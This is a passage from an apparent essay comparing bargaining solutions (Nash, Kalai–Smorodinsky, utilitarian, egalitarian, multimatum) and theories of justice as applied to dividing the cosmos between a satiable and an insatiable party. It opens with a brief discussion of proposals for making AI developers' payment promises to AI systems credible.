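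An AI that is easily satisfied is also easy to cheat, because one that needs only a 51% chance of payment might go on working for a company that broke almost half of its promises. Thornley and MacAskill urge developers to make real payments and suggest ways to strengthen their promises, such as company honesty policies and a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AI systems. Their most far-reaching option would give AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, which could give them a remedy when a developer didn't pay.

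## What other division rules give the same two parties

Some other rules also give a satiable party the smaller share, as Nash's does, but some divide the resources evenly, and one can give such a party most of them. The table compares five rules for a linear A and four versions of B: the exponential curve with k = 10, square-root utility, and utility that rises in a straight line up to a cap at either 20% or 80% of the resources. As before, neither party gets anything without an agreement. Each cell shows B's share, with B's fulfilment in brackets.

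| Rule | Exponential, k = 10 | Square root | Capped at 20% | Capped at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash: largest product of gains | 21.8% (89%) | 33.3% (58%) | 20% (100%) | 50% (63%) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky: equal fulfilment | 17.5% (83%) | 38.2% (62%) | 16.7% (83%) | 44.4% (56%) |
| Scaled sum: largest total fulfilment | 23.0% (90%) | 25% (50%) | 20% (100%) | 80% (100%) |
| Equal shares, before any trade | 50% (99%) | 50% (71%) | 50% (100%) | 50% (63%) |
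| Multimatum: rankings only | 50% (99%) | 50% (71%) | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

### Equal fulfilment

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced Nash's independence axiom with monotonicity, kept his other three axioms, and showed that the resulting four lead to a different solution. Monotonicity requires that if new agreements become possible that improve B's prospects, while the best outcome A could hope for stays the same, B does not end up worse off than before.

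Nash's rule can violate this. When B's utility rises in a straight line until it holds 80% of the resources, Nash's rule gives it 50%, which makes it 62.5% fulfilled. Now suppose B finds a way to meet 60% of its wants with a tiny holding, and needs the rest of the 80% only for its remaining wants. No share is worth less to B than before, and most are worth more. But Nash's rule now gives B only the tiny holding, so its fulfilment falls to 60%. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the same change lowers B's share from 44.4% to 26.7% but raises its fulfilment from 55.6% to 73.3%.

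The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When the parties have no fallback, both end up equally fulfilled, so u(y) = 1 − y:

- With the exponential curve, 1 − e^(−10y) = 1 − y, so y = e^(−10y). The solution is y = 0.175.
- With the square root, √y = 1 − y, so y = 0.382.
- With a cap at 20%, y/0.2 = 1 − y, so y = 1/6.
- With a cap at 80%, y/0.8 = 1 − y, so y = 4/9.

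B still gets fewer resources when its utility is more concave, as Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved along with their theorem about Nash's rule. Two parties with linear utility get half each. If B's utility becomes more concave while its values at nothing and at everything stay fixed, B is more fulfilled than before at every share in between. B is then more fulfilled than A at the old division, so it must give up resources until the two are equally fulfilled again.

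The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on how high B's curve is, whereas Nash's rule depends on its elasticity. Rausser and Simon draw two curves, one higher than the other at every share short of the whole. Under Nash's rule, a party with the higher curve can still get more than a party with the lower curve would, but under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule it always gets less.

Compared with Nash's rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives less to whichever party would have been more fulfilled. That party is B in three of the four examples. The exception is square-root utility, where B is 58% fulfilled under Nash's rule and A is 67% fulfilled, so B gains from the change. The B with a cap at 20% loses the most, dropping 17 percentage points of fulfilment while A gains about 3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule fulfils both parties equally, and A can't be completely fulfilled while B holds anything, so B can't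 be completely fulfilled either, however little it needs.

For a party with very small needs, the difference between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules is negligible. Nash's rule gave B about 73 star systems in the earlier example, where one star system out of 10^22 would half satisfy B. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives B about 67, which leaves it less than one part in 10^20 short of complete fulfilment.

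The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has its own odd feature, which comes from giving up independence. It gives a B with a cap at 80% only 44.4%, because B has no use for the last 20%, which it was never going to get. Nash's rule gives this B half, the same as a linear B. No rule avoids both problems while keeping Nash's other conditions. As Rachmilevitch notes in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, only Nash's solution combines those conditions with independence, and only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution combines them with monotonicity.

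The two rules also differ when several parties want the same thing. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) gives an example with three parties, two of which have identical values. If they divide one unit of utility between the two goals, Nash's rule gives two thirds to the shared goal, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives half. Treutlein thinks half is too little for two parties. But under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, an aggregative movement can't get more galaxies just by splitting into two parties.

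### The largest total fulfilment

A rule could instead add the parties' fulfilment together and make the total as large as possible. A loses one percentage point of fulfilment for each percent of the resources it gives up, so B should receive more as long as it gains more than one point from each extra percent. B's share is therefore the point where u′(y) = 1, or the cap if B reaches that first:

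- With the exponential curve, 10e^(−10y) = 1, so y = ln(10)/10 = 0.230.
- With the square root, 1/(2√y) = 1, so y = 0.25.
- With a cap at 20%, each percent brings B 5 points until it reaches the cap, so B gets 20%.
- With a cap at 80%, each percent brings B 1.25 points, so B gets 80%.

In the last case, B is completely fulfilled and A is only 20% fulfilled. If B's utility were linear, every division would have the same total utility, so the rule would not favor any of them. With a cap, B's utility rises slightly faster than A's until it reaches the cap, which is enough for the rule to give B everything up to that point. Even with a cap at 99%, B would get 99% of the resources.

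Other small departures from linear utility have different effects. B gets about 37% if it has a power function with an exponent just below 1, and about half if it has an exponential curve that is almost straight. The scaled sum favours a party whose curve stays steeper than A's over a wide range of shares, which a satiable party's curve may or may not do.

Peitler (2023) defends the scaled sum by arguing that a lottery shouldn't be better than both of its possible results. A lottery can have a larger Nash product than either of its results, but its scaled sum always lies between theirs.

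*Gains from trade* describes a project at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to find one way to merge competing values. The participants concluded that some weighted sum was probably right, but every way of choosing the weights had problems. Scaling each party's utility from 0 to 1 had the most good properties, though Armstrong calls it "very silly".

### Armstrong's mutual worth rule

Armstrong objects that simple scaling ignores power. He imagines a civilisation that spans a galaxy and a slug that may own a single leaf. If both their utilities were scaled from 0 to 1, the slug would get a sizeable part of the galaxy's output.

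His alternative divides each party's utility by what it would gain from controlling the other party's decisions. The civilisation could gain at most a leaf and the slug could gain a galaxy, so a leaf counts as one unit of utility for the civilisation and a whole galaxy counts as one unit for the slug. The rule then maximises the sum of these scaled utilities, and the civilisation's wishes dominate.

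Armstrong's rule is the same as the scaled sum if the parties start with nothing, but if they already own something, it can strongly favour a party that is nearly satisfied. Suppose that A and B each own half of the resources and B has the exponential curve with k = 10. B is already 99.3% fulfilled, so it can gain at most 0.7 percentage points. The rule rescales that possible gain to a full unit. As a result, B's holding rises to 66% of the resources and its fulfilment to 99.9%, while A's fulfilment falls from 50% to 34%.

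The same thing happens in Wei Dai's example of Alice and Bob, where Bob, who is nearly satisfied, ends up with 1.9 of the two units. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would leave each of them with the one unit they started with, since neither rule allows a deal that makes someone worse off.

Armstrong confirmed the calculation, but he attributed the result more to the small size of Bob's largest possible gain than to diminishing returns. A jump in Alice's utility at the right point could shift the outcome in her favour. Dai also noticed that if two parties have linear utility and one is slightly richer, the richer one gets everything. Another commenter added that the richer party would then refuse a gift that benefited both of them if it made the other party the richer of the two.

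Armstrong defends the rule by arguing that people who know nothing about their future trading partners should expect to win as often as they lose, and to gain more on average than under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Dai answered with the example of Alice, who is equally likely to meet someone slightly richer than herself or someone who owns almost nothing, so she would be as likely to lose everything as to gain very little. Armstrong replied that he had assumed complete ignorance about partners, and that people could restrict the rule to deals that leave nobody worse off. Treutlein rejects the unrestricted rule because rational agents won't join a compromise if they expect to lose from it.

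### Rules that need a common scale of value

Unlike the rules above, two well-known rules depend on whether fully satisfying B would be a greater good than giving A the whole cosmos. The plain utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the parties' gains, measured on a common scale. The egalitarian rule, which goes back to Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), gives both parties equal gains on such a scale.

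Let m be the value of fully satisfying B, divided by the value of giving A everything. For a B with the exponential curve and k = 10, the two rules give these shares:

| m | B's share under the utilitarian rule | B's share under the egalitarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0% | 99% |
| 1 | 23.0% | 17.5% |
| 100 | 69% | 0.1% |

When m = 1, the utilitarian rule is the scaled sum and the egalitarian rule is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When B's satisfaction counts for little, the utilitarian rule gives B nothing, while the egalitarian rule limits A to B's low level. When B's satisfaction counts for a lot, the utilitarian rule keeps giving B resources for small improvements, while the egalitarian rule treats a small share for B as equal to everything A has.

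At m = 0.88, the two rules and Nash's rule all give B 21.8%. This follows from the proof in the first section, which rescaled the parties' utilities so that Nash's solution gave each of them 1 and no other agreement had a larger total. On that scale, Nash's solution both equalizes the gains and maximizes their total. Nash's rule in effect chooses the one exchange rate at which a utilitarian and an egalitarian would agree, but his conditions don't imply that this rate measures how much each party's satisfaction really matters.

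Ethical views that do provide a scale can lead to extreme divisions. Suppose we measure value by the number of good lives, the reachable stars could support 10^35 of them, and B wants a society of ten billion people. Then m is 10^−25. If A can fit more lives into each star system than B would, the utilitarian rule gives A everything. The egalitarian rule allows A only as many lives as B, and A would need only about a thousandth of an average star system for them. Nearly all the rest would go to B, which has no use for it, or to nobody. A modified egalitarian rule could avoid this waste by doing as much as possible first for the worse-off party and then for the other. A would then get everything that B couldn't use.

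B might reply that its first few star systems are a matter of survival and count for more than any number of extra galaxies, which would make m very large. The utilitarian rule would then give B a generous share, while the egalitarian rule would give it only a sliver, because even a sliver would be worth so much to B on that scale. So a party can't know whether it wants a common scale of value until it knows both the scale and the division rule.

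### Rankings without curvature

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, use a rule that does not require measuring utility. For each party, it scores every outcome by the fraction of all possible outcomes that the party likes no better. It then selects the outcome that maximizes the lower of the two scores.

If B always prefers more resources, a 30% share is at least as good for it as 30% of the possible divisions, so B's score is 0.3 and A's is 0.7. An even split makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible. The shape of B's utility curve doesn't affect this, because parties with linear, square-root and exponential utility all rank the divisions in the same order. Echenique and Núñez open with an example of one party with linear utility and one with square-root utility.

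They also describe a procedure that leads self-interested parties to this compromise. A proposes a set of divisions. B can either pick one or reject the set and propose another at least as large, from which A must choose. If A offers every division that gives B up to 40%, B can reply with every division that gives it 60% or more. This set is just as large, and A's best choice from it gives B 60%. If A instead offers every division that gives B up to half, B can't do better than take half. A's best opening offer is therefore this one, which leads to an even split.

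The theorem assumes that parties are rarely indifferent between outcomes, so it doesn't cover the case where B has a cap and is indifferent between all shares above it. If we apply the scoring rule anyway, B gets 20% if its cap is 20% and half if its cap is 80%, the same as under Nash's rule.

The theorem also covers a B that regards extra resources as a burden. In one of Echenique and Núñez's examples, one party's ideal point is 0 and the other's is 1, and each dislikes outcomes more the further they are from its ideal. The compromise is one half, but it falls to one third if the second party's ideal is one half instead of 1. By the same calculation, a B whose ideal share was 20%, and who disliked 25% as much as 15%, would get 13.3%. Such a B ranks the largest shares near the bottom, so even a modest share gets a high score. Modest wants can therefore lower a party's share even under a rule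 that doesn't depend on curvature.

The result also depends on how we measure a set of outcomes. Echenique and Núñez prove that by changing the measure they can justify any efficient outcome in which neither party gets its ideal. If we counted orders of magnitude instead of star systems, from 1 to 10^22, the compromise would give B 10^11 star systems, roughly as many as in the Milky Way, and A would get nearly everything else. Echenique and Núñez call their approach pragmatic and don't claim to have solved the ethical problem of comparing people's satisfaction. They would like future work to derive the right measure from first principles.

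### Equal shares followed by trade

The simplest rule that ignores curvature gives each party half and lets them trade. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* develops a similar idea for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory owns a share of the person's resources proportional to the person's confidence in it, and the theories can then trade and make contracts as if they were people.

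Lloyd's main example is a donor who has 60% confidence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Lloyd finds it natural to split the money 60–40. Suppose the health theory's utility is the square root of its share, the other theory's is linear, and a lottery gives one of them everything if they fail to agree. The health theory has a 60% chance of winning, which gives it the same expected utility as a guaranteed 36% of the money. If bargaining weights are proportional to the donor's confidence, Nash's rule then gives health only half. Lloyd sees no reason why the right division should depend on how risk averse each theory is.

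In another of Lloyd's examples, Kathleen must decide how to use her working life and her money. According to one theory, the world most needs her to do climate research. According to the other, it most needs her donations to health charities. The climate theory can buy working hours from the health theory with money, including her wages from the research. But if a research career requires all her time, the climate theory may be unable to afford it, in which case the theories don't trade.

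If every galaxy is alike and each party cares only about what it owns, A and B have nothing to trade. If B has square-root utility, it keeps its half and is 71% fulfilled. If B's utility is capped at 20% of the cosmos, it has another 30% that it can't use. Whether this surplus has any value to B depends on what else A could offer in exchange.

### What a sated party could buy

The parties might differ in where they want their resources. Suppose 1% of the resources lie near Earth. B needs all of these and has no use for distant ones, while A doesn't care where its resources are. After an equal division of both kinds, B has half of the nearby resources and is 50% fulfilled. A will give up its half of the nearby resources in exchange for distant ones amounting to more than 0.5% of the total, and B can offer up to 49.5%. Any trade in this range completely fulfills B and leaves A with between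 50% and 99% of the cosmos.

Equal shares don't determine the rate at which the parties trade. If they trade one for one, 49% of the cosmos is wasted, because B keeps it but can't use it. If Nash's rule sets the rate instead, B gives up everything it can spare, because its surplus adds nothing to its utility. It ends up with 1% of the resources, as it would have if the parties had used Nash's rule from the start. B can get more from its surplus only if it wants other things as well.

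B might want its resources sooner. People who hope to live long lives in a good society may care a great deal about the next few centuries, whereas A can wait. Suppose A could use one early star system as a base from which to settle a thousand more galaxies later. A would demand at least a thousand galaxies in return for that star system, which is only one ten-millionth of the ten billion galaxies B would own after an equal division.

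B could also give A resources in return for limits on what A does with its own. Lloyd compares such contracts to a nondisclosure agreement, in which someone who knows embarrassing facts about you accepts money to keep quiet. In the earlier example, B abhorred a practice in A's galaxies, and A would lose 2% of its output by giving it up. If each party owned half of the cosmos, B could fully compensate A with about 1% of the total. If B needed only a tiny holding for itself, it would have enough left for nearly fifty such transfers.

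B may not have enough resources to compensate A for more burdensome restrictions. If B needs almost nothing for itself, it can compensate A for any restriction that reduces A's output by less than half. If B needs 20% of the cosmos, the limit is 37.5%. Compensating A for restraint also gives A a reason to take up, or threaten to take up, practices that it doesn't care about.

A party with a small share could get the same promise if the promise were part of the original bargain, as in the earlier example under Nash's rule. The party would be in a much weaker position if the issue arose later. If B had already settled for 73 star systems and then learned of the practice, even giving A all of them would compensate it for losing less than one part in 10^20 of its output.

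## Whether the smaller share is unfair

A theory of bargaining can predict what two parties will agree to or recommend what they ought to get. Nash's solution can be unfair only as a recommendation, though the laboratory results suggest it is often inaccurate as a prediction. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) report in *On Dividing Justly* that Nash claimed moral force for his approach and that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa criticised the claim in 1957.

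People easily confuse the two readings because a party can have good reasons to accept unjust terms. If B expects a ruinous war unless it settles for 5% of the cosmos, it should probably settle, but that doesn't show A was right to offer so little. Luban (1985), in *Bargaining and Compromise*, asks how to judge lopsided agreements that end a conflict. He considers this a hard philosophical problem and admits he has no solution.

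### The rich man and the poor man

A classic objection to Nash's rule, associated with Luce and Raiffa, involves a rich man and a poor man who will receive a sum of money if they agree how to divide it. Suppose the sum is $1,000, the rich man already has $1 million, the poor man has $10, and both have logarithmic utility. Nash's rule gives the poor man about $230 and the rich man about $770, so the richer party gets more, as in the earlier example of starting wealth.

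The two men have the same utility function. The rich man gets more because leaving with nothing would do him little harm, not because he wants different things.

Most views of justice favour the poor man. If a dollar does equal good to any two equally wealthy people, the utilitarian rule gives him the whole $1,000, and so does a rule that puts the worse-off person first. Someone who thinks existing wealth is irrelevant would divide the money equally. Nash's rule can't reflect the poor man's greater need, because it doesn't compare what a dollar is worth to each man. But it does give him less because his second hundred dollars matter less to him than his first.

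A satiable group resembles the poor man if it starts with nothing and needs its first few star systems to survive. But the comparison is weaker in another respect, because the poor man could put the other $770 to good use, while a group whose wants are nearly fulfilled has little use for more galaxies.

### Threat advantage

Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, used game theory to arbitrate between two neighbours, a jazz trumpeter and a classical pianist, who disturb each other when they play. Matthew, the trumpeter, would rather they both play at once than neither play. Luke, the pianist, would rather have silence. Matthew therefore has less to fear if they can't agree, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings of play to Luke's 17.

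In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) denies that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice. He argues that people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling their claims by force and cunning, so those principles can't rank claims by each person's capacity to intimidate. Rawls also changes the instruments in Braithwaite's example to make the result look worse. If Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays the violin, then on Braithwaite's analysis it is fair for Matthew to drum as often as he likes. Rawls objects that the analysis lacks a morally acceptable starting point.

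Matthew's advantage over Luke comes from minding the noise less, not from being stronger or richer. A's advantage over B similarly comes from fearing ruin less. So Rawls's objection also applies when A and B would both get nothing without an agreement, because B dreads that outcome more and A therefore still has the advantage.

Rawls adds that the economist Amartya Sen found a similar ethical defect in Nash's solution in 1970. Sen's example was a labour market with high unemployment, where workers may accept terrible wages because they would otherwise starve. Even if a wage divides the gains symmetrically, with starvation as the workers' baseline, we can still say that the employers exploit the workers.

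Rawls asks what principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, where they would not know their wealth, talents, conception of a good life or even their aversion to risk. Nobody could then exploit another person's caution. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later statement of the same idea, in which Rawls says a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time.

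Taking away A's bargaining advantage doesn't necessarily give B more. Suppose B has the exponential curve with k = 100, so Nash's rule gives it 4.6% of the resources. Someone who had an even chance of being A or B and wanted the highest expected fulfilment would also give B 4.6%. Someone who wanted the less fulfilled party to do as well as possible would give B only 3.4%. B gets half if the people behind the veil compare resources instead of fulfilment. Rawls compares people's shares of what he calls primary goods, such as rights, income and wealth, so his theory is closer to the last approach.

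An equal division is only a starting point for Rawls. *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls 1958), an early version of his theory, allows an inequality if every party can expect to gain from it. If B can use only 1% of the cosmos, it neither gains nor loses when its share falls from 50% to 1%, so this inequality narrowly fails the test. It would pass if A offered B any small benefit in return, such as a promise to give up a practice that B dislikes. A party with square-root utility would need a much larger benefit, because it would value the galaxies it gave up.

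### Judging a division by utilities alone

Kibris (2008) points out that Nash's model treats two negotiations as the same problem if they have the same feasible payoffs and disagreement point, even if one is about medicine and the other about yachts. The economist John Roemer objected to this approach in *The Mismarriage of Bargaining Theory and Distributive Justice* (1986). In his reply, *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (1986), Scanlon agreed with Roemer that a theory of justice must consider which goods people are dividing as well as how much satisfaction the goods produce.

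On Scanlon's view, a strong preference for something gives a person only a weak claim to it. The claim is stronger if it rests on an interest that other people can recognise, such as food, shelter, education or the freedom to practise a religion. B's claim to its first star systems easily meets this standard if its members would live there. A's claim to its ten-billionth galaxy and B's claim to a galaxy it would leave empty are both harder to justify in this way.

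Roemer and Scanlon disagree about whether a person's capacity for satisfaction is a resource. In one of Roemer's examples, Andrea and Bob get different amounts of satisfaction from corn because their endorphin levels differ. Roemer argues that someone who wants to equalise resources should count the endorphins too, and that this kind of reasoning ultimately leads to equal welfare. The argument would favour A over B, because B's ability to be happy with a few star systems would count as wealth it already has, and A would need more galaxies to be as well off.

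Scanlon rejects the general argument because people don't regard all their preferences as means to satisfaction. They want preferences that survive reflection, and wouldn't change them just because others would be easier to satisfy. B's members may be content with little because they think a modest life is a good one. It would be odd to treat that conviction as good luck and reduce their share to make up for it.

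### Needs, tastes and beliefs

Yaari and Bar-Hillel tested whether people judge a division by utilities alone. Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University between 1978 and 1980, who answered a question at the end of their entrance examination. Each chose the most just way to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who could not trade afterwards.

Three versions of the problem gave Jones and Smith the same utility functions for different reasons. In one, both men wanted the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body got 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith's got 50 milligrams from either. In another, the men differed in taste. Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and detested avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. In the third, the men only believed that the fruits contained these different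 amounts of the vitamin, and nobody knew the truth.

| Division | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122 people) | Beliefs (145 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets 6 grapefruit and 6 avocados | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| Jones gets 6 grapefruit, Smith gets the rest | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Jones gets 8 grapefruit, Smith gets the rest | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| Jones gets 9 grapefruit, Smith gets the rest | 8% | 24% | 4% |
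| Jones gets 12 grapefruit, Smith gets the rest | 2% | 35% | 7% |

If Jones gets 8 grapefruit, each man gets 800 milligrams of the vitamin, or believes he does. If neither gets anything without an agreement, Nash's rule gives Jones all 12. Hardly anyone thought that division just when the men had different needs, but it was the most popular choice when they had different tastes.

The gap widened when Smith got less from each fruit. When his body extracted only 20 milligrams, 82% of a new group still wanted to equalise the vitamins, which now required giving him 8 of the grapefruit. When he would pay only 20 cents a pound, just 6% chose that division and 47% gave Jones all the grapefruit. In both cases, Nash's rule gives the same division as before because the change only rescales Smith's utility.

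People were also willing to compensate for need only up to a point. When Smith's body extracted 9.1 milligrams, equalising the vitamins meant leaving Jones with 2 grapefruit, and support for that division fell to 38%.

These results support Roemer's point that utilities don't contain everything relevant to justice, but they don't test concavity, because every utility function in these versions is linear in the amount of fruit and so nobody becomes satisfied. Smith, who needs more fruit for the same benefit, resembles A more than B. Respondents who thought of A's huge appetite as a need might therefore want to give it more galaxies, while those who thought of it as a taste might not.

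In another version, Yaari and Bar-Hillel changed what the men needed but kept the same set of possible utilities. Smith now needed only avocados, and Jones needed half an avocado with each grapefruit. Support for equal benefits fell to 37%, and 38% chose the Nash outcome, up from 2% in the original problem about needs. Equal benefits would now leave 4 grapefruit that neither man could use, whereas the Nash outcome gives Jones all the grapefruit and splits the avocados evenly. A dislike of waste can't be the whole explanation, since 23% chose a division that left 6 grapefruit unused.

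Some respondents may have given Jones everything that only he could use and then divided the rest equally. That principle would be harsh on a satiable party. If B could use at most 20% of the cosmos, A would get the other 80% and half of the 20% that both could use. B would get only 10%, half of what Nash's rule gives it.

A model by the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf (2018) suggests that people might learn to treat equal gains as fair. Agents who bargain repeatedly can come to see both equal shares of a good and equal gains in payoff as focal points, and they tend to settle on equal gains when the two conflict. He takes this as support for comparing people's utilities when judging a division. If A and B measured gains by fulfilment, equal gains would again mean fewer galaxies for B.

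### Arguments for the smaller share

Both parties do better under Nash's rule than they would without a deal. A defender of the rule can point to this, but it is weak evidence that the division is fair, because both would also gain if B got a thousandth of its Nash share. Sen's starvation wage likewise leaves both sides better off than no deal. Mutual gain is a reason to make some agreement, but it doesn't determine which one.

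A better argument is that a satiable party may get almost everything it wants. Rawls thinks that questions of justice arise when people make conflicting claims under moderate scarcity. If B can use only the Milky Way, its claims conflict with A's over just one galaxy in 20 billion, and Nash's rule gives that galaxy to B. That leaves almost nothing for a principle of justice to settle. If B's utility curve flattens gradually instead, the argument depends on how soon it flattens, because B has little to complain about if its wants are very small but more if they are moderate.

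An equal split could also leave B with billions of galaxies it has no use for. Anyone who thinks A would do even a little good with those galaxies has a reason to let A have them. But this reason holds only if B really has no use for them. B might reasonably want a reserve, because people can misjudge their future wants and because a group with 1% of the cosmos depends on the goodwill of a neighbour with 99%.

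Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* defends Nash's rule on grounds of justice. It replaces Nash's independence condition with a principle from Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. Suppose one agreement gives the parties utilities of 5 and 3, and another gives them 4 and 6. Swapping the parties' positions in the second agreement gives them 6 and 4, which is better for both than 5 and 3, so the principle rules out the first agreement. The principle is attractive because it doesn't matter who occupies which position.

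Combined with the condition that the units of utility don't matter, this principle leaves only the Nash solution. Suppose A has linear utility and B has square-root utility. An even split gives them utilities of 0.5 and 0.707, and Nash's division gives them 0.667 and 0.577. If we multiply B's utilities by 0.9, B gets 0.636 from the even split and 0.520 from Nash's division. Swapping the two utilities in Nash's division then gives A 0.520 and B 0.667, so both get more than they do from the even split, and the principle rules the even split out. Any agreement with a smaller Nash product than another can be ruled out in the same way, with a suitable multiplier.

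The two conditions are hard to justify together. Swapping positions is a good test of fairness if a score of 0.6 for A means the same as 0.6 for B. But if we can freely multiply B's scores by 0.9, the two scores don't mean the same thing, and it is unclear why A should care that the swapped scores are higher. Someone who thinks we can compare the parties' utilities will reject the rescaling, and someone who thinks we can't may reject the swap.

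### Justice as the outcome of a bargain

Barry's *Theories of Justice* (1989) contrasts two ideas of justice. The first says that just terms benefit everyone involved, given what each could do alone. The second connects justice with impartiality. The smaller share is much easier to defend under the first idea, since a party might have no reason to cooperate on terms that ignored its bargaining strength. Under the second, we need a reason for the smaller share that B could accept without first considering how much it fears a breakdown.

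In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier bases morality on mutual advantage. He argues that rational people would all benefit from constraining their pursuit of self-interest, and that the right constraints are those they would accept in an ideal bargain. His bargainers know who they are and what they want. Each first claims as much as they could get, and they settle on the outcome that makes the largest concession as small as possible, with each concession measured as a fraction of what that bargainer stood to gain.

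With two parties and no fallbacks, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which often gives a satiable party less than Nash's rule does. Such a party might therefore do worse under a bargaining theory designed as an account of justice.

Gauthier sets the starting point of the bargain so that nobody benefits from having made others worse off. This rules out much of what troubled Rawls, but it may not help B. In the race for 10,000 units described earlier, Nash's rule gave B, with logarithmic utility, about 1,380 units. If we remove the race and leave each party with one unit when talks fail, B gets only about 1,230, because although A has lost its strong fallback, B fears breakdown even more. B would do much better if a fair starting point already gave it half, because it could then refuse any worse terms.

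Ken Binmore tries to defend a version of Rawls's egalitarian conclusion using only rational self-interest. He keeps the veil of ignorance, but treats it as a device real people use to choose among social arrangements they can sustain without outside enforcement. They need a common scale for comparing one another's gains, and Binmore thinks social evolution supplies it.

He also expects the scale to change over time, until the division people regard as fair is the one they would have reached by ordinary bargaining under Nash's rule. A society of A's and B's would then come to see the smaller share as fair. That might explain people's attitudes, but it doesn't justify the division, because the scale would have adjusted to fit their bargaining strength.

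Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, does not claim that bargaining outcomes are just. He accepts that intuitions about fairness give everyone an equal say, but sees no way to avoid compromises that reflect each side's power. In his main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to eliminate the suffering in them. Each group has a 50% chance of winning control of the future. By protecting the species the ecologists care about most and removing the animals they care about least, the two groups could each get 60% of what they want instead of an expected 50%.

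Tomasik suggests that a compromise should roughly reflect each side's chance of winning a fight. He is probably right that a powerful party won't accept much less than it could take. But power doesn't explain all of A's advantage. In the race for 10,000 units, the two sides have equal chances, so a division by power alone would be even. B gets far less under Nash's rule because it dreads losing. A would be almost exactly as well off with half as it would be if it fought, so the balance of power doesn't require A to ask for more.

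### Satiety, need and fear

B's utility curve may rise steeply and then flatten for several reasons. B may be content with a few star systems, it may need them to survive, or it may value every galaxy equally but dislike gambling. If the curve is the same in each case, Nash's rule gives B the same share, but some of these reasons give B better grounds for complaint than others.

A party whose utility levels off after a small amount of resources has the weakest complaint about getting the smaller share. It loses almost nothing, and its members could look at the other party's vast territory without wanting it. They might still object to having so little influence over what happens elsewhere, but that would mean their wants weren't satiable after all. A group with moderate wants has a stronger complaint because it loses things it would have valued.

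The argument changes when a party needs some of the resources to survive. In an earlier example, B got most of its utility from a tiny holding and valued everything beyond it linearly. Nash's rule gave B more than that holding only if B already owned it. If B needs the holding to survive, A in effect uses that need to obtain billions of galaxies, as in the poor man's case but on a larger scale.

One remedy is to exclude survival needs from the bargaining. *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes* (Tesfatsion, 1985) studies a rule that meets people's needs first and then divides the remainder equally. If B needs 1% of the resources to survive and A needs nothing, B gets 50.5%. A less demanding rule would guarantee B the 1% and let the parties bargain over the rest. B would then get about half if it valued the rest linearly, and only the 1% if it didn't value the rest at all.

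A risk-averse party that values all galaxies equally has the strongest complaint, because its fulfilment falls in proportion to its share. Its risk aversion doesn't strengthen A's claim to the galaxies it gives up. Rawls's veil of ignorance is relevant because it hides people's aversion to risk as well as their wealth. If A has deliberately made a breakdown in negotiations more frightening, A is also responsible for part of the advantage it exploits.

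Fear can also rest on a mistake. In another of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's questions, two brothers inherit an estate worth $1,000. Reuben is sure it is worth $1,200, Simeon is sure it is worth $800, and neither will ever learn what the other received. Among 62 respondents, most trained in economics, 52% would give each brother $500. The other 48% would give Reuben $600 and Simeon $400, so that each would believe he had half. If B accepts little because it underestimates what the cosmos contains, about half of such judges may be satisfied that B is content. The others would want to know what B would accept if it were well informed.

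Bargainers may respond to such differences too. Zwick and Mak suggest that how far people can exploit a bargaining advantage may depend on where it comes from. They add that people demand less fairness the more they have to give up for it. A might readily give a desperate B a few extra star systems, but if the alternative was giving B half the cosmos, A might find reasons to think a third was fair.

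We can tell which kind of party B is by looking at its choices between guaranteed outcomes instead of gambles. If B would wait years for its ten-billionth galaxy, or give up something else it values, it isn't satiated. How B got its values may also matter, for example if B is an AI system that developers deliberately designed to be satisfied with few resources.

### Expensive tastes and utility monsters

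B can also ask why A should get more just because its appetite is endless. Philosophers discuss a similar problem, which they call expensive tastes. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a person who cultivates a taste for champagne and plovers' eggs, and then needs more money than others to be equally satisfied. He argued in 1981 that justice doesn't require others to pay for this, and that people should start with equal resources and decide what to do with them. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mention another of his cases, a sculptor who needs very expensive materials, as one that doesn't clearly belong under needs, tastes or productivity.

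Nash's rule gives a party a larger share if its desire for more resources diminishes more slowly than the other party's, but it doesn't reward expensive tastes in general. Two parties with linear utility each get half, even if one needs far more galaxies than the other for the same satisfaction. But if two parties have square-root utility and one of them becomes linear, its share rises from half to two thirds. On Dworkin's view, that party should have to pursue its larger ambition with its own half. The other party's complaint is even stronger if the ambition was acquired or feigned to get more.

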